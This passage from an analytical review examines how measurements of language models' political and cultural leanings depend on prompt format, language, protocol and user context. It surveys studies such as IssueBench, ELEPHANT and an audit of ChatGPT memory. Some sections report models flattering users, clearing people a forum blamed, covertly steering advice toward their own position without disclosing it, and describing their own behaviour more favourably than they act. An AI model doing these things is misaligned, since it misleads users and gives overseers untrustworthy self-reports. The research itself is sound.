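They also tested a less direct measure. GPT-4o rewrote 600 job application letters in pairs that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models rated the letters. Changing the number of points on the scale significantly affected ratings on five of the six value dimensions. Asking the models for reasons before they rated the letters affected three dimensions, and telling them to act as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach also affected three. Replacing opinion questions with a practical task therefore did not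 make the results stable.

To test extrapolation, they had the models answer a 24-question survey as people from 65 countries, and grouped the countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions. They then repeated the grouping with fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the groups matched the originals little better than chance. The same was true of the real human data, so the result is a reason for caution about judging any culture from a few issues, rather than evidence of a defect in language models. For example, a model's match with Japan on family life is weak evidence that it also matches Japan on religion.

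Steering the models towards a country's views also worked poorly. When the models answered as people from a named country, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. Using software to optimise the prompt with examples reduced this ratio to 1.94. Part of the gap probably arises because a model that gives one answer per question can't match the range of answers in a divided country. Wedgwood and colleagues found modest gains from naming a country, which is compatible with this result because a model's answers can move closer to the human answers and still be far from them.

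In a last experiment, Khan and colleagues retested a claim that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. When they forced it to choose between saving people from different countries, it ranked the countries unequally, as the earlier study had reported. When they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time. Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced choice produced the ranking. That is too strong if it means the ranking is random, because they reproduced it. But the ranking doesn't show that the model would treat people unequally when it is free to decline. The neutral answer could also be a habit learned in tuning.

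### Why another study found models consistent

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They had GPT-4 write, paraphrase and translate questions on more than 300 topics, producing about 8,000 questions in four languages. They measured how much a model's answers varied across paraphrases of a question, related questions on a topic, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. They also gave the American questions to 165 people.

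Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the people, or more so. Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19 across related questions, compared with 0.29 for the people, on a scale from 0 (no variation) to about 0.46. Like the people, it was much more consistent on some topics than others, scoring about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights.

The comparison somewhat favors the models, because Moore and colleagues used probabilities for the models but single answers for the people. A model that moves from 60% "yes" to 40% "yes" counts as changing a little, while a person who moves from "yes" to "no" counts as changing as much as possible. Using probabilities may also help explain why base models scored as more consistent than tuned ones, since a model that spreads its probability evenly across the answers to every question will vary little.

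Even so, the finding is compatible with that of Khan and colleagues, largely because the two studies make different comparisons. Moore and colleagues compare a model's variation with a person's, while Khan and colleagues compare it with the differences between countries, which are small. Suppose that two countries average 0.50 and 0.58 on a question, and that a change of format moves a model from 0.48 to 0.60. A person's answer might shift as much if they were asked twice, so the model is no less steady than a person, but the shift changes which country the model is closer to.

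The studies also changed different things. Moore and colleagues mostly reworded questions whose answers amounted to support or opposition, while Khan and colleagues altered the options, the scale and the model's role. Model size matters too, because the smaller models Moore and colleagues tested usually had an order bias, like those in the census experiment. Together, the results suggest that a tester can often trust a large model's broad stance on a topic like women's rights, but not a small difference in its score or a single answer about euthanasia.

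### Placing models on a cultural map

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (August 2026), Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much of a model's apparent position on a cultural map is noise. The map's axes run from survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular values. Answers to ten survey questions, on subjects such as happiness, trust, God, abortion and national pride, determine a position on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad put these questions to 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers and compared the results with those of 88 countries.

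Each model answered every question after 30 different system prompts. These combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average person" or "a typical individual", with three tones. The standard tone only introduced the question, the friendly one invited the model to share its thoughts, and the combative one told it to be direct. The researchers also repeated one prompt ten times to measure random variation. For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

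NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers to the repeated prompt, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another. For example, Phi-3 Mini rated how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. Its answers had a standard deviation of 1.40 across repeats and 1.51 across prompts. The models' averages had a standard deviation of 2.16, so Phi-3 Mini's ratio is (1.40 + 1.51) / 2.16 = 1.35.

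Of the 117 pairs of model and question with enough answers, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1. The median ratio was 0.87 and the highest was 5.56. These figures depend partly on adding the two kinds of noise together, which Nguyen and Ahmad chose as a cautious upper limit. If the two are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. Phi-3 Mini's ratio would then be 0.95, and it would pass, so pairs just above 1 are borderline cases rather than clear failures.

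| Model | Self-expression | Secular values | Median ratio | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 0.00 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 0.71 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 60% |
| Yi 6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 90% |

Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen2.5 3B moved by at most 0.11. A model's size was a poor predictor of its stability, as the two versions of GPT-4o show. Claude's ratio is probably too low, because the researchers' set-up recorded no random variation for it.

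Two of the 12 models have no position on the map. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT 7B, which its developers tuned for Arabic, refused the question on national pride. Counting refusals as unchanging answers would have made these models look very reliable on those questions.

Despite this noise, the ten remaining models were all in the self-expressive half of the map under the standard tone, and the other two tones moved them further in that direction on average. Nguyen and Ahmad take this as confirmation that models lean towards Western values. The results support the shared direction well, but "Western" is a loose description of that half of the map. The two smallest Qwen models scored so high on secular values that they lie beyond the edge of the chart.

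The models can share a lean even when the ratio is high, because the "signal" in the formula is the spread between models, not their distance from people. Imagine that all 12 models rate abortion between 8 and 9 out of 10, in a country where people average 5. The models barely differ, so the signal might be 0.4. With noise of 0.6, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio this high means the models can't be reliably ranked on abortion, but all of them clearly rate it higher than the public does.

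A low ratio can mislead in the opposite way. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of homosexuality after the first prompt differed from its rating after 25 of the other 29 prompts. Its ratio is only 0.57 because the models disagreed so widely on this question that Claude's changes were small by comparison.

Nguyen and Ahmad stress that the ratio tests reliability, not validity. In an earlier run, they had replaced the survey's question, "How important is God in your life?", with one about "the role of God", partly because AceGPT sometimes refused to answer the original. The median ratio was 1.45 with their wording and 0.95 with the survey's, so the rewording had made the answers noisier as well as hiding the refusals.

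### Verdicts on rewritten Reddit posts

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva apply similar tests to r/AmITheAsshole. They collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in 11 ways. Some rewrites changed a trivial detail, such as the weather. Others added a persuasive sentence, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The rest changed what the paper calls the point of view, by replacing the forum's slang or telling the story in the third person. Reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all 100 kept the original conflict. Four models then gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts.

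The researchers counted a verdict as a flip when it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post. On a smaller set of texts, they also changed the protocol by asking for the explanation before the verdict or moving the instructions into the system prompt. The table shows the flip rates, and its first column shows how often the three original runs were not unanimous.

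| Model | Original runs not unanimous | Trivial edits | Persuasion | Point of view | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 21.0% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 27.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 30.0% | 21.0% |
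| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

Trivial edits probably do change a few verdicts in every hundred, although the researchers regard the 7.5% for these edits as ordinary random variation because it is below the 8.3% in the first column. But three runs are more likely to contain a disagreement than one new run is to differ from the usual verdict. If a model gave an unusual verdict one time in 20 on every post, its three runs would disagree on about 14% of the posts, but a single new run would differ from the usual verdict on only 5%.

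The point-of-view rewrites flipped 24.3% of verdicts, well above any estimate of the noise, but much of this effect may come from removing the forum's language rather than from changing who tells the story. The posts were already in the first person, and one rewrite kept them that way while replacing forum language such as "AITA" with plainer wording such as "Am I at fault?". That rewrite flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the one in the third person. The change in wording could matter because "asshole" and "at fault" don't mean quite the same thing.

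Flips after persuasion are harder to interpret because the added text may contain new evidence. If the person who left the birthday dinner adds "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", a sensible judge might change the verdict. Adding that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Adding that the narrator had done nothing wrong also raised it, by 1.9 points, so the verdicts did not simply follow whichever view was stated confidently.

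The researchers tested the protocols on 1,200 original and rewritten texts. Verdicts under two different protocols agreed 67.6% of the time overall, and between 72.0% and 77.5% of the time on the 100 unedited posts in that set. The paper concludes that the protocol matters more than anything else tested, but this comparison isn't quite fair, because the 1,200 texts had a larger share of verdicts that flip easily, which produces more flips whatever the researchers change. The set had equal numbers of four verdicts, while more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party. Those verdicts are the most stable, with a flip rate of 8.9%. The paper gives two flip rates for verdicts that blame nobody, 30.2% and 54.0%, and both are far higher.

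GPT-4.1's repeated runs almost always agreed, but moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed 39% of its verdicts. It was the most reliable of the four models by one test and the least reliable by another. Using models that reason at length before answering did not solve the problem, since four of them still changed their verdicts in 19.4% of the protocol comparisons.

In all four models, posts that received different verdicts across identical runs were also more likely to have their verdict flip after a rewrite. A tester who can't test many rewrites can therefore ask the original question several times and treat posts with mixed results as undecided.

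An unrelated passage in the prompt can also change a verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) preceded moral questions with short descriptions of pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experiences, such as a picnic or a foul smell. On 250 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, these descriptions shifted the probability of a verdict by up to 28% on average. The direction of the shifts differed between models, so there is no simple way to correct for them.

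In a separate test with short, clear-cut dilemmas, unpleasant passages lowered the probability of the moral choice by up to 30 percentage points compared with no passage, but by at most 9 points compared with a neutral passage. Much of the effect seems to come from adding irrelevant text, whatever its mood. Three of Shaw and colleagues' four models have only three or four billion parameters, and one of these shifted the most on the clear-cut dilemmas. The results are a reason to keep earlier conversation out of a test, but they don't give a good estimate of how far a current flagship model would shift.

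### Comparing ranks instead of scores

The order of the models may stay the same even if their scores shift with every change of format. GYROval's approach is based on this possibility. Its 224 scenarios cover the same cultural dimensions as Nguyen and Ahmad's map, and each offers two defensible choices. In some the model advises a person, and in others it acts on its own, chooses for someone or judges another person's behaviour. Twenty models answered each scenario at least 30 times, and 11 of them also did so in Russian and at a second temperature.

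The model's role made a large difference to the scores. Averaged over all the models, the share of secular or individual-freedom choices was 57.3% when the model acted on its own and 79.7% when it judged someone else. To find out whether the ranking survived such shifts, the researchers used Kendall's W, which is 1 when every condition ranks the models identically. Without ties, the formula is:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

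There are m conditions and n models. S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total across conditions and the average total. Suppose three models rank 1, 2, 3 in English and 1, 3, 2 in Russian. Their totals are 2, 5 and 5, and the average is 4, so S = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and W = 72/96 = 0.75. This value is less impressive than it looks because random rankings average 1/m, which is 0.5 for two conditions and 0.25 for four. A reader therefore has to know how many conditions a value of W comes from.

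The rankings agreed more than chance would predict across every change tested: role, topic, language and temperature. Most of that stability was at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both dimensions, while the small model T-lite ranged from 19th to 4th on one dimension. Ranks can therefore support a claim that a model is among the most secular of the 20, but not that the ninth is more secular than the twelfth.

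Ranking models can't reveal a bias that is the same in every condition, and GYROval may have one. Its options were always in the same order, and the secular or individual-freedom choice was the second option in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify it automatically. A model that tends to pick the second option would rank high in every role, topic and language, so the ranking would look very stable. The researchers report that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but its details are missing from their records, and they plan a rerun with the options reversed. They also didn't vary the wording of the scenarios or give the scenarios to people.

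Such stability can be misleading, as a study cited in *GYROval* shows. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 tuned models 29 psychological questionnaires that contain statements worded in opposite directions. A person who agrees with "I keep my desk tidy", for example, will usually disagree with "I leave things lying around". In the human samples, scores on the two kinds of statement correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82. For the models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed more with a statement also agreed more with its opposite. A questionnaire worded in only one direction would have made this tendency to agree look like a consistent personality.

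### Checks to run before reporting a score

No single test covers all of these problems. The table lists the main checks and, for each one, the claim a tester has to give up if the result fails it.

| Check | What a failure rules out |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same prompt at least ten times | Reporting one answer as the model's answer |
| Reverse or rotate the options | Saying that the model chose an option for its content |
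| Use several faithful rewordings and tones | Giving a precise position, or ranking models that are closer together than the shift |
| Add typos or an unrelated passage | Saying that the answer depends only on the question or the facts of the post |
| Ask for the explanation first, and move the instructions | Describing a verdict without the protocol that produced it |
| Present the opposite statement | Treating agreement as a stance |
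| Add a neutral option | Saying that the model has a preference when it is free not to choose |
| Compare the result with an even split, and with how evenly each group's answers are spread | Saying that the model represents one group better than another |
| Repeat the test on other topics | Extending a result on guns to politics in general |
| Rank the models separately in each condition | Saying that one model is more liberal or secular than another |
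| Count refusals for each question | Saying that the score covers the most contested questions |

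## Checking the results against ordinary use

Few people give chatbots multiple-choice survey questions. They ask for a school essay, a summary of the news or advice about a relative, and only a small share of these requests concerns politics. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) went through 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They kept the English ones, filtered out those that were obviously irrelevant, such as programming requests, and had GPT-4 pick out those that touched on a political issue, which left about 32,100. A leaning that shows up in poll answers may not show up in replies to such messages, so researchers have begun to test those replies directly.

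### Essays and blog posts on political issues

IssueBench takes both its topics and its wording from these messages. Röttger and colleagues grouped the political messages by subject and extracted 212 issues, from capitalism to the Yugoslav Wars. Four graduate students also went through 8,700 requests for help with writing, replacing the issue in each with a blank and deleting any words that took a side. They left everything else unchanged, including spelling mistakes such as "poeem", and the result was 3,916 templates. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"), and combining these with the templates makes 2,490,576 possible prompts.

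For their own experiments, the researchers used 1,000 of the templates and collected five replies to each prompt from eight models from late 2024. Another model sorted the replies into six categories: only for, mostly for, neutral, mostly against, only against, and refusal. On 500 replies that people had also labelled, this model sometimes confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never labelled support as opposition.

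They define a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its replies to the neutral prompts fall into one category. GPT-4o mini had a default stance on 180 of the 212 issues. The stance was neutral on 69 of these, including the ethics of abortion, and for or against on the other 111. Taking a side is unobjectionable on some issues, such as domestic violence, but the model also wrote consistently in favour of gender-inclusive language and of cutting carbon emissions, on which Americans are divided. The other seven models behaved similarly.

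Instructions usually overrode the model's default leaning. GPT-4o mini mostly complied on 167 issues when told to write that something was good, and on 197 when told to write that it was bad. Instructions worked less well when the model leaned strongly the other way.

The researchers compared the models with American voters on 20 of the issues. They used the answers of self-described Democrats and Republicans on iSideWith, a website where visitors vote on policy questions, and scored each party's voters and each model from −1 (all against) to 1 (all in favour). On average, the models were about 0.3 from the Democrats and 0.8 from the Republicans. On ten issues, they were more extreme than either party. Democrats split almost evenly on the death penalty, with a score of −0.04, while the models scored about −0.5.

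The website's visitors are volunteers, and 20 issues may not represent American politics, but these weaknesses probably don't explain such a large gap. Tuned models therefore seem to lean liberal in essays and blog posts, as Santurkar and colleagues found they did in answers to Pew's polls, though the size of the leaning may differ.

### Texts for a Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to the Swedish election of September 2026 and found no clear preference for any party. The team, led from Chalmers University of Technology, translated 77 of the templates, including requests for speeches, tweets and policy briefs. They combined each template with each of 107 issues, most of them from online questionnaires that match voters with parties. Six models received three versions of each prompt and produced 148,302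 responses, about 1% of them blank.

The questionnaires also give the positions of all eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the issues, on a scale from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement). The researchers placed each model's texts on the same scale and calculated the model's average distance from each party. The table shows four of the models and four of the parties, ordered from left to right.

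| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle of the Swedish political landscape".

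The scale makes such a result likely. No party has a position of 0, so a model that wrote a perfectly balanced text on every issue would be between 1 and 2 away from every party. All the distances in the study lie between 1.45 and 1.92. We can't tell from them whether a model shares the views of the political centre or takes no side. In IssueBench, by contrast, a balanced text could match a divided group of voters, such as Democrats on the death penalty.

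The neutral prompts also differ. A neutral prompt in IssueBench asks for an essay about capitalism, while the Swedish paper's example asks for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro". A model that follows the Swedish prompt will argue for the euro. This probably helps explain why no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals, even though they include leaving the EU and leaving NATO.

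Excluding Grok, the models on average supported two opposing proposals on gender, scoring 0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act. This also looks more like compliance with the request than a position on gender.

The differences between models are better evidence, because every model received the same prompts. GPT's texts were mostly neutral on 77 issues and Grok's on only nine. Grok leaned to the right of the others on migration, crime and gender, scoring −0.46 on a third legal gender and 1.92 on repealing the Act. That fits Elon Musk's stated wish to bring Grok closer to his own views. These results need caution, partly because Gemini 2.5 Flash classified all the texts and the researchers had not yet finished checking a sample of its labels against two human coders' labels.

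### Thirty-word answers to American questions

A newspaper test from the same summer gave a very different impression. The Washington Post asked six models political questions and limited each answer to 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. When asked about Citizens United, the 2010 ruling that loosened restrictions on corporate spending in elections, OpenAI's model answered that the decision should be overturned, while Google's and Anthropic's models each presented opposing views.

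The questions came from a study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, in which 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 older models on 30 topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were biased towards Democratic views. They rated Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Simply telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans.

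The Post found a similar pattern in newer models. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the percentages, which appear below beside the Swedish results. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 appear in both studies under the same version name. The other rows compare different models from the same company.

| Company | Swedish issues with mostly neutral texts | Swedish issues with mostly one-sided texts in favour | Post answers with only left-leaning arguments |
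|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77 of 107 | 2 of 107 | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 11 of 107 | 38 of 107 | 70% |
| Anthropic | 31 of 107 | 21 of 107 | 43% |
| xAI (Grok) | 9 of 107 | 50 of 107 | 40% |
| Google | 43 of 107 | 27 of 107 | 7% |

OpenAI's model was the most balanced of the five in Sweden and the most one-sided in the Post's test. Answer length may explain part of the difference, since the Post's 30-word limit leaves little room for a second point of view. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more space to give context. But Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers despite the limit, and the Dartmouth and Stanford researchers found a leftward slant in longer answers. The word limit may therefore exaggerate the lean, but it probably doesn't create it. The Swedish texts range from tweets to 1,000-word compositions, so comparing the different types could help settle this, but Bruinsma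 and colleagues have not yet done so.

How left-wing a model appears also depends on the country. OpenAI's model argued against the death penalty and for single-payer health care, which puts it on the left in the United States. The Swedish list has no question on the death penalty, and its health care questions include whether central government should take over the system. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that models look more centrist in Sweden because Swedish politics is generally further left.

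The two studies also scored different things. The Swedish researchers recorded whether a text supported the proposal in the prompt. Their proposals include both lowering taxes and introducing a wealth tax, so a model that argued for both would score somewhere in the middle. The same model might favour higher taxes every time it was asked an open question about taxing the rich, and the Post would score all of those answers as left-leaning, however mild they were.

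Both results can therefore be right. The Post's result is a better guide to what an American might get from a short, direct question, while the Swedish result is a better guide to what a voter gets when asking for a text about a particular proposal. Neither shows exactly what chatbot users see, because both teams accessed the models through programming interfaces (APIs) rather than the companies' apps. OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini.

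More balanced answers aren't always better. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. The Decoder points out that some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI published its test of political bias in October 2025. It has about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question on each of 100 topics, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". A grading model looks for five faults:

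- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying it
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The result is a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias, while charged prompts produced a moderate amount, especially charged liberal ones. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score 0, so a reader would need their score to judge how much of a model's 0.1 is bias.

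OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The share of political responses that are biased would be far more informative, because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of the political ones could be biased without contradicting the estimate.

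Anthropic instead uses pairs of prompts that ask for help with the same topic from opposing sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a party's health policy. A grading model judges whether the two replies are equally thorough and helpful. The November 2025 version has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic published *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) before the US midterms, and *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* gives the new scores as 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Claude Opus 4.7.

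The comparison between companies is less reliable than it looks from the scores. In the 2025 test, the Claude models ran with a system prompt containing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the grader, but this is a smaller problem because GPT-5's judgments of even-handedness matched its judgments 92% of the time.

A high score on paired prompts also doesn't show what a model does when the user takes no side. A model could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still give only the arguments against it when someone asks what to think. This may be why Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers to the Post, even though Anthropic's models score well on Anthropic's own test. Anthropic separately measures how often replies acknowledge opposing views, and Sonnet 4.5's replies did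 so only 35% of the time.

### Siding with the person who asks

Most of these tests give the model little information about the user, but people often make their views obvious. Mundada and colleagues found that models mention fewer opposing viewpoints when the user's beliefs are apparent. The posts on r/AmITheAsshole test the same tendency in a more personal setting, because each writer has an interest in being told they weren't at fault.

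*ELEPHANT* measures social sycophancy, which it defines as protecting the user's self-image too much. It compared eight models with people on two sets of requests for advice. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, far more often than people did. When the forum had blamed the writer of a post, the models wrongly cleared the writer 42% of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 18% to 65%.

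"Wrongly" here means contrary to the forum's judgment, but a later version of the test doesn't rely on that judgment. It gives the model the poster's account of a dispute, then the same dispute from the other person's point of view. If the model sides with the narrator both times, it has contradicted itself. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 of these pairs and 1,000 single posts to compare models' chat interfaces with their APIs. As its title indicates, the results differ between the two, which is another reason not to treat a test of the API as a test of the app.

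Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that some of the measures count good manners as deference. In psychology, a person is *receptive* if they show that they have considered someone's view, even if they reject it. For example, a model might tell the writer of the dinner post, "I can see why an expensive meal felt unfair, but leaving before the food came was unkind." This reply blames the writer, but its first half could count as validation.

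To test this, the researchers took forum comments that blamed the poster and had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite them to be more receptive without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored substantially higher for sycophancy. Among replies that blamed the poster, the more receptive ones also tended to score higher for sycophancy (correlation of 0.64).

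They then showed 200 people pairs of replies, each with an original and a more receptive version that reached the same conclusion. On a seven-point scale of quality, people rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.50 points higher. For replies that models had written, the gain was only 0.13 points, presumably because those were already polite. People's preference for a reply doesn't prove that it is good for them, since they may enjoy flattery. But the overall pattern was the same among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong, and they had less reason to want the poster flattered.

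This is a strong objection to scores based on tone, such as the 76% for validation. It does not affect the finding that models cleared 42% of the people the forum had blamed, because that figure depends on the verdict. The two problems are also connected in practice. Isley and colleagues found that telling a model to be more receptive could also make it more deferential, and that first anchoring the model to its own judgment could prevent this.

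### An audit of real ChatGPT accounts

A regular user's chatbot may also draw on earlier conversations, a factor Bruinsma and colleagues left out of their study. A team at Princeton tested the effect of these conversations in the last days before the US midterms and published early results in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension used each person's own account to ask ChatGPT about the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

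The researchers asked ChatGPT every question four times from each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers used memory. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same, so the researchers subtracted the usual difference between two answers with the same setting from the difference between answers with different settings. For example, if answers differed by 0.6 points across settings and by 0.5 within a setting, the effect of memory would be 0.1 points.

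ChatGPT's memory added a difference of about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, or 0.12 standard deviations. On average, it moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to questions about voting, both with memory on.

Even when the average change is this small, the change can be larger for some users. One Democrat in Michigan, whose main concern was protecting democracy, got an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3 with memory on, which recommended the Democratic candidate. But a single pair of answers can differ by chance, so this example is weaker evidence than the average.

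The audit comes closer to ordinary use than any of the API tests, though political scientists wrote the questions and the participants had to agree to install the extension. It probably understates the effect of personalisation, because even with memory off, a model can often see the user's name and approximate location. The results are preliminary and cover one product over four days.

These findings complicate any claim about a chatbot's "default" politics, because a model's answers can lean one way on average and still shift towards each user's views. But the shifts in the Princeton study were small enough that a test without user history should give a reasonable picture of how ChatGPT answers most people's election questions.

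### When advice follows the model's own side

A user who wants help with a decision may get something different from both a poll answer and an essay. Pradhan and colleagues measured this by comparing replies to users who leaned in opposite directions. They first used forced choice to find out which side a model picks, then scored each reply from −4 to 4, with positive numbers for the model's side. If *a* is the score when the user leans towards that side and *b* the score when the user leans against it, then:

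own influence = (a + b) / 2

ask influence = (a − b) / 2

A model that always backs the user completely scores 4 and −4, so it has an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4. A model that scores 3 and 1 has an own influence of 2 and an ask influence of 1. It favours its own side whatever the user thinks, but less strongly when the user disagrees.

When told to argue a given side, a task much like Anthropic's paired prompts, the models had an average ask influence of 3.87 and an own influence close to 0. When a user described a decision and asked for help thinking it through, every model followed the user less. For example, Qwen3.8-27B picked REST over GraphQL, two ways of building software interfaces. It wrote a strong case for GraphQL when told to, but argued for REST when a user leaning towards GraphQL asked for help deciding.

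On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral and Qwen still mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 promoted its own side, and the other two usually reached no verdict. All six models promoted their own side most strongly on moral dilemmas and least on public policy. Tests of political balance may therefore understate how much a model steers someone who asks about a personal dilemma, such as a quarrel with a brother.

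The steering also affects which side the model criticises. When users leaned against the model's choice, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when users leaned towards it. Pradhan and colleagues report that 85% of the replies criticising the user's position did not mention that the model had its own view, and they call this pattern covert steering.

"Covert" suits a reply that looks like a neutral survey of the options but makes one of them look worse. It is too strong for some of these replies. Grok gave a verdict in nearly every reply, so its users could see that it disagreed with them, but it almost never described the verdict as its own opinion and so counts among the models that disclose least. The 85% figure doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of reply. The method also assumes that forced choice reveals a real preference, which is doubtful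 for Claude Sonnet 5 because it seldom took a strong position on policy.

### Asking a model to predict its own behaviour

Asking a model how it behaves would take much less work than collecting thousands of replies. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether this works on nine evaluations of behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and giving in to users. They tested six small or medium-sized models, plus three flagship models both with and without extra reasoning, for a total of 12 set-ups.

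In one evaluation, a user pushes back after the model has answered a factual question correctly, and the researchers record how often it abandons the right answer in each school or university subject. They then ask the model to predict those rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject. Across all the evaluations, the correlation between prediction and behaviour was as follows:

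| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
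| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions helped, but a model's answers about itself were no better than answers about AI agents in general. Other models' descriptions of themselves fitted it better than its own did. Without these comparisons, the 0.24 might have been mistaken for modest self-knowledge. The flagship models were no better at describing themselves than the small ones.

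The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On a scale from 0 to 1, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour that were 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

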